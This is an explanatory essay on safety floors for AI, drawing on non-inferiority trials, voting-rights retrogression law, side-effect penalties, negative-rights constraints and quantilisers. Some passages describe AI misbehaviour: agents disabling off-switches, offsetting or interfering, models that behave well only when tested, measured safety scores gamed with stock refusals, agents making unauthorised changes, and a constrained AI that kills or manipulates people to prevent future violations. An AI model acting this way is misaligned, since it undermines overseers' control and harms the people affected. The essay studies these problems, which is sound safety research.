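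How often biocreep happens is less clear than how it could happen. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) tried to estimate the true effects behind the non-inferiority trials registered over seven years. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* states its conclusion about the average trial in its title. This is a reason not to rely on margins alone, but it doesn't mean treatments have been getting worse. If most new treatments are as good as the old ones, a loose margin does little damage. The same is true of AI models. A comparison of two generations, such as ODCV-Bench's, can't reveal a slow decline over many.

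### Simulations of repeated updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated biocreep in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies update such software under a procedure approved in advance, without a new review each time. The researchers asked what would happen if a company kept proposing updates, including harmful ones.

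One study of updates to diagnostic software measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower.

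In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved model under four rules.

| Rule | Slowly worsening updates | Alternating improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
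| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The first version was a good baseline when the updates were getting worse, but a poor one after the software had improved. Once sensitivity had reached 0.80, a model could lose most of the gain and still beat the first version. Comparing with every approved version worked in both simulations. For a single score, this is the same as comparing with the best approved version so far.

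That rule also controlled errors more strictly, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of the baseline. A company that proposes many bad updates will eventually get one through by luck. If each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 40%. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the rule an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds. Each new test used up part of the budget, and the company got that part back when the test left the window. They also tested each update only on data collected after the company proposed it, so that the company could not fit its software to the test.

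The stricter rule approves good updates more slowly. When every proposed update really was four points better on both measures, average sensitivity over the period was 0.75 under the strict rule, 0.77 when the comparison was with the last version, and 0.79 when the company could release every update. When the patients changed in a way that kept altering which model was better, the strict rule did worse than never updating, ending with a sensitivity of 0.63 compared with 0.77. Feng and colleagues accept that their strict rule can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that a regulator who wants both might have human experts do a full review every couple of years and use an automatic rule in between.

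### Measuring the risk of falling below the best cycle

*SAHOO* applies the best-so-far baseline to a language model that repeatedly revises its own work. After each cycle, it fits a straight line to the earlier quality scores and uses the line to predict the next one. It then estimates the regression risk for a margin δ below the best earlier score:

risk ≈ Φ( (best score − δ − predicted score) / σ )

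Here σ is the standard deviation of the earlier scores, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given number. If the best score so far is 0.80, the margin is 0.02, the prediction is 0.79 and σ is 0.02, the risk is about 31%. The method raises this risk estimate if scores have been trending clearly downwards. It recommends a warning and a possible pause when the risk crosses a threshold. The main threshold in the experiments was 0.803, so a predicted 80% chance of regression would not have crossed it.

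*SAHOO* uses a different baseline to measure what it calls goal drift. It compares each cycle's answers with the initial model's, because comparing neighbouring cycles could miss a gradual change. The drift index combines differences in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of answers. Unlike a floor, the index counts any large change as drift, including an improvement.

In the experiments, Qwen3-8B worked on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles each. Average quality rose from 0.680 to 0.768. The paper reports 170 regressions in 3,780 cycles, 117 of them from a single task whose scores repeatedly rose and fell.

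These results are weak evidence that the safeguards work. There was no comparison run without them, so regressions might have been just as rare without the safeguards. The floor applied to answer quality, which is a safety property only for the truthfulness tasks, if at all. The paper also gives inconsistent convergence rates, 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another. When the unusual task is excluded, the paper's counts imply a regression rate of about 1.4%, twice the 0.7% it reports.

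### What the developer has to prove

Suppose an old model fails 10 of 500 safety prompts and a new one fails 15 of 500. The failure rate has risen from 2% to 3%. To see how much of this could be chance, the developer can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n is the number of prompts for each model. The interval runs from about −0.9 to +2.9 percentage points. The new model could be slightly safer than the old one, or it could fail more than twice as often.

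Whether the new model passes depends on who has the burden of proof. If the rule is "no significant regression", the model passes, because the interval includes zero and nobody has shown that safety fell. If the developer must show that the new model is at most one point worse, it fails, because the top of the interval is well above one point.

Under the first rule, a developer with a small test is more likely to pass. The standard formula for the size of a non-inferiority test shows how large a test the second rule needs. When both models have the same true failure rate p, the number of prompts for each model is

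n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / m²

where m is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of approving a model that is worse by exactly the margin to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an equally safe model an 80% chance of passing. With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of one point, each model needs about 3,100 prompts. The table gives approximate chances of passing under each rule when the old model's true failure rate is 2%.

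| Rule | Prompts per model | New model also fails 2% | New model fails 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant regression | 500 | 97.5% | 83% |
| No significant regression | 3,100 | 97.5% | 29% |
| Shown to be at most one point worse | 500 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Shown to be at most one point worse | 3,100 | 80% | 2.5% |

With 500 prompts, the first rule usually passes a model that fails 50% more often than the old one, and the second usually blocks a model that is just as safe as the old one. A larger test makes both rules more accurate, but only the second gives the developer a reason to run one.

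The developer can use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones. If half of each model's failures are on prompts that the other also fails, those prompts cancel out, and about 1,600 are enough instead of 3,100. Tests of rare failures still need many more prompts. Suppose both models fail once in 10,000 tasks, and the developer wants to show that the new model's failure rate is no higher than 1.5 in 10,000. This would take more than 600,000 prompts per model if each model got separate ones. Medical researchers face the same pressure, and *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that they may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials.

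### When passing the test means little

Even a large non-inferiority test proves nothing if it can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. *Through the looking glass* explains why this problem, called a lack of assay sensitivity, is worse for non-inferiority trials than for trials meant to show an improvement. If a trial can't detect differences, a company hoping to show an improvement will fail, but one that only has to show its drug is no worse may succeed because the two treatments will look alike.

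Two models that both refuse all of 10,000 crude requests for bomb-making instructions would pass a strict floor, even if one of them complies with a slightly reworded request. The European Medicines Agency recommends adding a placebo group where possible, to check that the trial can detect an effective drug. An AI developer could similarly include a model without safety training. If that model also passes, the test is too easy. This check could still miss a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

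Old results can also mislead. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists the assumption that the existing treatment works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier placebo-controlled trial. In AI safety, this assumption is doubtful because people keep finding new jailbreaks. A model that resisted 98% of attacks two years ago may resist far fewer today. A developer that uses an early version as the baseline should therefore keep that model and retest it alongside the new one.

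Two groups in a trial look more alike when some members receive the other group's treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The worse treatment may then become the standard for the next trial, which is how biocreep starts. Something similar could happen when a developer compares two models in real use. If the true failure rates are 2% and 4%, but the other model answers 10% of each group's requests, the measured rates will be 2.2% and 3.8%, which shrinks the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.6.

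### The objection that a floor protects a bad status quo

A non-inferiority trial is worthwhile only if the existing treatment is good. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that we learn little from showing that one unproven therapy is no worse than another. An AI floor has the same limitation. *SAHOO* acknowledges that if its initial model is misaligned, it measures drift from a misaligned starting point. Voting law in the United States has also relied on such a floor.

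Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to states and local governments with a history of discrimination in voting. Before changing an election rule, they had to prove to the U.S. attorney general or a federal court in Washington that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or abridging the right to vote because of race. Congress required this proof in advance because some governments had been replacing each discriminatory rule with a new one as soon as a court struck the old one down.

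The word "retrogression" entered U.S. voting rights law with the Supreme Court's *Beer v. United States* (1976). New Orleans, whose population was 45% Black, elected five of its seven councillors from districts and two from the whole city. No Black candidate won a seat between 1960 and 1970. The city's new map raised the Black share of registered voters in one district from 50.2% to 52.6%, and the Black share of the population in another from 49.4% to 50.6%. A lower court rejected the map, noting that Black voters would probably win only one of the seven seats, when their share of registered voters would entitle them to 2.42 under proportional representation.

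The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to three. The majority held that Section 5 was meant to prevent changes that made minority voters worse off, so a map that improved their position could not have the forbidden effect. The two citywide seats were outside the review because they had existed since 1954 and the city was not changing them. Justice White, dissenting, thought that Section 5 entitled Black voters to the opportunity to elect at least three councillors.

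The status quo was starker in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* (2000). About 20% of people in this Louisiana parish were Black, but voters had never elected a Black member to its 12-member school board, according to Walsh (2000) in *Law & Courts*. A local civil rights leader proposed a map with majority-Black districts, and the board chose one with none. The old map had none either, so both sides agreed that the new one made nothing worse. The federal government argued that the board had still acted with a discriminatory purpose.

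The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Section 5 forbade a discriminatory purpose only if the aim was to make minority voters worse off. The majority wrote that the baseline was the status quo, "however discriminatory it may be", and that Section 5 "prevents nothing but backsliding". The approved map would also become the baseline for the next one.

The majority defended the floor by pointing out that when a proposal fails, the old rule stays in force, and it may be even worse than the proposal. In the 1976 case, Justice Marshall had already answered that a government can rarely keep its old map for long. New Orleans had to redraw its districts every ten years, so a rejection would have forced it to return with a fairer map. But while the dispute went on, New Orleans held no council elections, and the councillors from 1970 or their appointed successors stayed in office.

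The same disagreement applies to an AI model that is slightly safer than its predecessor but still unsafe. Blocking the new model does harm if the developer would then keep the old one in use, but it may be worthwhile if the developer would soon produce a much safer model.

In 2006, Congress amended Section 5 to forbid any discriminatory purpose, including one that would leave minority voters no worse off than before. It also made clear that the law protected their ability to elect the candidates they preferred. The second change reversed part of a 2003 decision on a Georgia map, in which the court had allowed a broader assessment of minority voters' influence. The dispute was partly about which metric to use, since a map can reduce the number of districts where minority voters can elect their preferred candidate while increasing the number where they have some influence.

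In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval because it relied on decades-old data. Section 5 remained law, but it no longer applied to places that only the formula had covered. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to create a new formula. A floor can therefore lose its force without any change to the standard if the rule for deciding who must meet it goes out of date.

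### The same failure rate on more tasks

A floor on a failure rate can also miss an increase in harm from wider use. If a model fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks and completes a million tasks a month, it causes about 1,000 serious failures a month. If its successor has the same failure rate but completes ten million tasks a month, it causes about 10,000. The successor passes even a floor that allows no increase in the failure rate, although the number of serious failures has risen tenfold. Harm could increase even more if people also trust the successor with more important work.

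### Three ways to strengthen a floor

One reply to the bad-status-quo objection is to add an absolute threshold T to the floor:

S(x) ≥ max( T, S(b) − m )

American voting law had a similar combination. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act allowed people to challenge existing rules as well as new ones, and courts compared those rules with what the right to vote ought to be. The majority in the 2000 case relied on this when it said that opponents could still sue over a map that had passed Section 5.

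The threshold should also apply to the system already in use. Suppose T is 90 and the current model scores 40. A candidate that scores 60 would fail, but if the threshold did not apply to the current model, the developer could keep using the worse of the two. A regulator could avoid this by allowing the candidate as a temporary replacement, with a deadline for reaching 90, or by requiring the developer to withdraw the current model.

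Another reply is to raise the baseline after every gain. This prevents drift and stops a developer from losing earlier gains, but it doesn't force a developer with a poor first model to improve. It may discourage improvement, because each gain commits the developer to a higher standard. A rule could instead require every release to beat the last one by a set amount. That comes close to maximisation and shares some of its problems, since near the top of a scale the remaining gains may come from errors in the proxy.

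Because use is growing, the floor should apply to total risk, which is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. If use grows tenfold and failures stay as harmful, the failure rate must fall to a tenth of its old value to keep total risk constant. In the example, that means one failure in 10,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a developer would need about 30,000 representative test tasks without a serious failure.

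However, a developer that counts only its own model's failures can overstate the added risk. Suppose another system previously handled the nine million additional tasks and failed on two in every 1,000. Before the switch, the two systems together caused about 19,000 failures a month, 1,000 from the developer's model and 18,000 from the other. Afterwards there are 10,000, so the developer's own total has risen tenfold while the overall total has fallen by almost half. But if people would otherwise not have attempted the additional tasks, the 9,000 extra failures are all new. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know what its new users would have done without the model, which its safety tests can't measure.

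## What happens when an AI agent is itself told not to make things worse?

The floors described so far apply to developers, who compare one version of a system with another. A developer can also give an agent a floor on the state of the world, such as an instruction not to reduce the number of fish in a lake. "Do not lower the number by your own acts" forbids the agent from catching or poisoning fish, but lets it ignore people who fish there. "See to it that the number does not fall" instead sets a goal, which the agent could pursue by disabling other people's boats.

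The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for moral rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. If respect for rights is the goal, a person should keep the total number of violations as low as possible, even if that means committing one. A standard example, which D'Alessandro (2024) discusses in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is killing one person to prevent five other killings. A side constraint against killing forbids this, while the goal of minimising killings requires it.

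### Penalties for side effects

Developers can specify an agent's task, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. An impact measure is a general penalty for changing the world, which the developer subtracts from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

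task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has departed from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Impact measures penalise side effects instead of forbidding them, because a strict constraint would rule out too much. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state could never make an omelette, since it can't unbreak the eggs. With a suitable penalty weight β, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. An impact measure is not a side constraint in Nozick's sense, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

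The simplest measure of departure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability:

d = average over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

Here R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75.

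Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure how an action changes the agent's ability to earn other rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i that the agent could earn after taking action a in state s, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent could earn 10 points of each of two auxiliary rewards after doing nothing. An action that changes these amounts to 8 and 13 has a penalty of (2 + 3)/20, or 0.25, before multiplication by λ.

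This method assumes that developers may specify the task wrongly and want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet. The experiments used random auxiliary rewards, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect.

### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline determines which changes count against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

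- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began
- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action

They tested these in small simulated grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt neither helps nor delays it. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent took the sushi away. If the person ate it, the agent could no longer restore the starting state, so the penalty gave the agent a reason to stop the meal. This is interference, which means blocking a change that the agent didn't cause. The starting-state baseline encourages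 interference because it penalises the agent for losses, whoever causes them.

In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, then put the vase back and let it break. Undoing a useful result to return to the baseline is called offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the agent loses one point for each such step and 15 steps remain. It earns 35 points in total if it leaves the vase safe, but 48 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks two steps late.

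The table shows the results for relative reachability when states that take longer to reach count as less reachable.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it away (interference) | Agent saves it |
| Inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it, then puts it back (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it |

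If the measure does not depend on how long it takes to reach a state, the inaction baseline also passes the vase test. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off incurs no penalty for the agent to avoid.

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. After the agent has moved the vase, an intact vase is part of the new baseline. However, the simple version of this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks at a later step, when it would break even if the agent did nothing. Researchers deal with this by predicting what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and comparing that with what would happen if it had not acted.

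### Why a penalty for losses alone is not enough

Relative reachability penalises only losses, like a floor, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that has been shut down can't get any reward, so disabling the switch increases the reward it can get compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

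In one test, an agent in a grid could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. Agents using relative reachability, or a version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only losses, disabled it. An agent using full attainable utility preservation left the switch alone and passed four other tests, including versions of the vase and interference problems. But it relied on a perfect model of the grid to look nine steps ahead, and a version that learned without such a model disabled the switch.

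Krakovna and colleagues also found that losses-only penalties failed a test of this kind with the inaction baseline. But they note that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making changes that people want. Their exact version of relative reachability is impractical outside simple grids because it has to compare every pair of states. Turner and colleagues expect their method to scale better, since it needs only an estimate of how much of each auxiliary reward the agent can obtain.

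### The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. Krakovna gives an example in a blog post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but with stepwise inaction the open door becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it.

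In the other example, a car will keep moving at a constant speed once the agent has accelerated, and there is a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, it would hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing, so the collision brings no further penalty, but braking probably would. The ordinary inaction baseline compares the collision with a world in which the car never moved, so it gives the agent a reason to brake.

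Stepwise inaction can't resolve this trade-off, because it removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the useful kind. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but leads to interference. Krakovna argues that the ordinary inaction baseline can resolve the trade-off if the task reward covers every state in which the task remains done. In the vase example, suppose the agent earns five points for each step on which the vase is safe, instead of 50 for moving it. With a one-point penalty on each step, keeping the vase safe for 15 steps earns 60 points, while putting it back after two earns only 8.

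This solution requires developers to specify the intended result well, though they still don't have to list all the unintended ones. When they can't specify the intended result well, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward.

Inaction may also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes nothing worse compared with a crash, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise it. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define a default that suits every task.

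Both measures are also limited because they track what the agent can do, which may differ from what matters to people. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner notes that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's options. He adds that preventing all unwanted side effects would require some knowledge of what people value.

### Side effects of language-model agents

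Agents built on language models already cause side effects of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong record or writing to the wrong person. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% still included an unauthorised change, so measuring only task success would have missed them. Violations were most common with ambiguous requests, occurring in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap.

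The benchmark judges each action by what the user authorised, rather than by what would have happened without the agent. This separates wanted from unwanted changes, but someone has to define the authorised changes for every task. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly used tests to study harmful actions by language-model agents, although some build guards that limit an agent's permissions or block actions that are hard to reverse. The paper also tested training as a way to teach caution, but none of the trained models learned to ask for clarification when a contact's name was ambiguous.

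### The case for building on negative rights

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, by Bajgar and Horenovsky, proposes constraints that refer directly to what people value. Negative rights protect people from interference, for example with their lives or property, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. Bajgar and Horenovsky want every AI system to treat negative rights as side constraints on its main task. A robot told only to keep a house clean might kill the inhabitants or lock them out, but the constraints would require it to clean without doing either.

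They give several reasons for keeping the constraints separate from the goal. Governments that disagree about what AI should achieve may still agree that it should not kill or torture people. Developers of different systems can share and test the same safeguards. And general rights may cover situations that a list of specific prohibitions would miss.

To make the rights precise, the proposal defines a behaviour as compliant if a designated system of courts or commissions would judge it so. An AI system would learn to predict those judgements and estimate the risk that a plan violates a right. It would reject plans above a very low risk threshold and penalise the rest according to the likelihood and severity of the violation. The threshold has to be above zero because almost every action carries some risk.

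The penalty must also be large enough that success at the main task can't outweigh a serious violation. The paper proposes a penalty of R_max / p, where R_max is the most the system can earn from its task, and describes p as the probability with which the system should respect the right. Read literally, this makes the penalty far too small. At p = 0.999 it is barely larger than R_max, so the system could accept an almost certain violation in exchange for the full reward. The formula works if p is instead the largest acceptable chance of a violation. If R_max is 100 and p is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000, and any risk above 1 in 1,000 carries an expected penalty greater than the maximum reward.

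Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a system could follow the wording of a constraint while defeating its purpose, or manipulate the people who judge it. They consider such manipulation one of the main open problems. They also accept that AI could respect every negative right and still do far less good than it might.

### Could an agent that follows constraints be dangerous?

D’Alessandro argues that an AI system could follow respectable moral constraints and still threaten humanity. His main target is moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits of the same size. From this principle he derives an argument against having children:

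1. Creating a person causes that person both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Creating a person is therefore wrong.

An AI system that accepted this conclusion might simply refuse to help anyone create new people. If its constraints apply only to its own acts, it would have no reason to kill people to stop them from having children. But D'Alessandro describes two ways it might go further.

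If an AI system expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, and so to bring vast numbers of people into existence, it may want to stop its future self from taking part. If it minimises its own total violations, it could then decide to kill or disable everyone now. The system might also prefer a world in which everybody follows the rules. In that case, even if it is forbidden to use force, it could try to persuade people to stop having children, and might succeed if it is persuasive enough.

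Future acts become a danger when the agent treats its constraint as a goal again and tries to minimise its own violations over time. A penalty for expected violations can have the same effect, since committing one violation now may prevent ten later. Bajgar and Horenovsky's risk threshold should stop this, because it would block the first violation regardless of how many later ones that violation would prevent. D'Alessandro objects that a threshold alone is arbitrary and doesn't rank the options it forbids, so a system forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction would have no basis for choosing. A penalty based on severity could provide that ranking.

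The proposal also makes the argument against having children harder to apply. Courts treat killing as a violation of the right to life, but they don't consider ordinary parenthood a violation of the child's rights. A system that correctly predicted their judgements would reject the argument's conclusion. This protection would weaken if the system could influence the courts.

D'Alessandro also discusses a related argument by Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), which concludes that people should do as little as possible. Even a drive to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive children, and so which people come to exist. The driver then becomes a partial cause of all the harms in those people's lives, whereas somebody who stays at home only allows harms to happen. D'Alessandro agrees with Unruh (2023) that causing harm is worse than allowing it only if the behaviour raises somebody's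 risk of harm beforehand, and that a drive to the shops doesn't raise any particular person's risk. This reply doesn't settle the argument against having children, which depends on weighing harms against benefits rather than on the difference between causing and allowing.

Referees for D'Alessandro's article questioned whether a system with such principles would shut itself down, and whether it would feel responsible for what later versions of itself did. He replies that developers would probably replace a system that shut itself down, perhaps with one that couldn't. On later versions, he argues that a person facing brain surgery that will turn them into a murderer would feel responsible for preventing the crimes, and he compares a system facing modification to that person. He accepts that cases involving copies are less clear.

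D'Alessandro suggests theories based on self-ownership, including Nozick's, may avoid some of these problems, because creating a person doesn't obviously involve using that person without consent. But these theories may make it harder to justify stopping someone from engineering a deadly virus in a garage. He also thinks most people who found that their moral theory permitted human extinction would take this as evidence against the theory, but that developers can't count on an AI system to do the same.

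## Where do the two approaches overlap?

Developers usually want the most useful system that meets their safety floor, so most floors are paired with a score to maximise. A developer can often replace the floor with a penalty in that score. Other designs limit maximisation without protecting one particular property, either by keeping a system close to known behaviour or by giving it a target it should not exceed.

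### Replacing a floor with a price

Let U(x) be the usefulness of system x, S(x) its safety score and S₀ the floor. The developer's problem is to

maximise U(x) subject to S(x) ≥ S₀

The developer could instead

maximise U(x) + λ · (S(x) − S₀)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the number of usefulness points that one point of safety is worth. Suppose that for some λ the winner of the second problem has a safety score of exactly S₀. Its combined score then equals its usefulness. Any other system that meets the safety floor has a combined score at least as high as its own usefulness, so a more useful system would have had a higher combined score and won. The winner therefore also solves the first problem.

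A suitable λ does not always exist. In the earlier example with three candidates, A scored 99 for safety and 30 for usefulness, B scored 90 and 75, and C scored 86 and 85. With a floor at 90 the developer picks B, and any λ between 2.5 and 5 gives the same result. Now suppose B's usefulness is only 65. B is still the most useful candidate that passes the floor, but no λ selects it, because C beats it on the combined score whenever λ is below 5 and A beats it whenever λ is above about 3.9.

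A suitable λ does exist if the developer can mix options freely. Sending 69% of requests to C and 31% to A gives an average safety of 90 and an average usefulness of about 68, which is better than B. At a λ of about 4.2, A and C tie for the best combined score, and this mixture solves the original problem. But it meets the safety floor only on average, because most requests go to C, which scores 86 on safety.

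In reinforcement learning, policies can be mixed in this way. If both usefulness and safety are expected rewards, and at least one policy scores above the floor, the right λ exists, although the solution may have to choose some actions at random. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural network parameters, because averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a bad one.

### Why a fixed price is not a floor

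Suppose a training stage makes a model more useful but less safe. After x units of training, safety is 94 − x and usefulness is 60 + 10x − x²/2. With a safety floor of 90, the developer stops at x = 4, where usefulness is 92. At that point, more training adds usefulness at a rate of six points per point of safety lost, so the matching weight on safety is λ = 6.

The developer then finds better training data, and usefulness becomes 60 + 13x − x²/2. With λ still at 6, the combined score is now highest at x = 7, where safety is 87. The floor would still stop training at x = 4, but matching it now requires λ = 9. A fixed λ lets safety fall whenever the same loss of safety yields more usefulness than before, which tends to happen as training methods improve.

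The developer can deal with this by changing λ during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (S₀ − S))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while safety is below the floor and falls while it is above. With η at 0.5, λ goes from 6 to 7.5 to 8.25 and safety goes from 87 to 88.5 to 89.25, approaching 90. The model is below the floor throughout this process, so the method suits training in a simulator better than learning in real use. The gradient correction that Entesari and Fazlyab apply to fine-tuning works out a new price at every step, since the multiple of the safety gradient that it subtracts plays the role of λ.

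### Why the chosen system usually sits on the floor

If the most useful system already meets the safety floor, the floor changes nothing and the right weight on safety is zero. Otherwise, the developer can gain usefulness by giving up safety until it reaches the floor. In the original example, usefulness peaks at x = 10, where safety is 84, so any floor above 84 changes which model is chosen, and that model's safety equals the floor.

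A noisy test is most likely to misjudge a system whose true safety is close to the floor. Suppose a developer has six versions with true safety scores of 92, 91, 90, 89, 88 and 87, each more useful than the one before, and the test has a standard error of one point. If the developer picks the most useful version that scores at least 90 on the test, the chance that its true score is below 90 is 18%. With ten versions at each level, the chance rises to 86%, because the developer has more chances to find a useful but unsafe version with a lucky score.

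Requiring proof of non-inferiority would help. If a version had to score about 92 to show that its true safety was at least 90, the chance of choosing one below the floor would drop to under 2%, even with ten versions at each level. But the developer would then usually have to pick a version with a true safety of 91 or 92, giving up some usefulness.

### How a floor becomes a target to game

When the floor limits usefulness, the developer benefits from anything that raises the measured safety score, even if it doesn't improve safety. Suppose training the model on a few stock refusals adds three points to the measured score and changes nothing else. In the original example, training can now continue to x = 7. Measured safety is still 90, but true safety has fallen to 87, and usefulness has risen from 92 to 105.5. This can happen without the developer intending it, because an automatic search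 over training settings would find the same trick if it improved the result.

With a floor, however, the developer gains nothing from inflating the score further once the floor no longer restricts usefulness. In this example that happens when the trick adds six points, since the developer would not train beyond x = 10 anyway. A developer who is maximising the safety score benefits from every extra point, however it is obtained.

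### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The weight β of the KL penalty in language-model training is also a price. Using the penalty corresponds to maximising reward while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time, and its reward is five points higher than that of every other answer. With β at 5 the probability rises to 2.7%, and with β at 1 it rises to 60%.

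The KL penalty protects whatever the reference model did well, including things nobody thought to test, but only loosely. If the reference model does something disastrous once in 1,000 answers, a policy with a KL divergence of only 1 from it could do the same in about 22% of answers. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a very small KL divergence while actually being no better than the reference model.

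### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with a firmer limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, an agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would instead work as follows:

1. Take a baseline distribution over actions, such as what a careful human trader might do.
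2. Rank the actions by the proxy score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

Each action that remains is 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action has a probability of zero. So for any cost c that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the baseline

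With q at 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. If the human trader would cause a crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the quantiliser's probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The developer doesn't have to describe the harm or even know that it exists.

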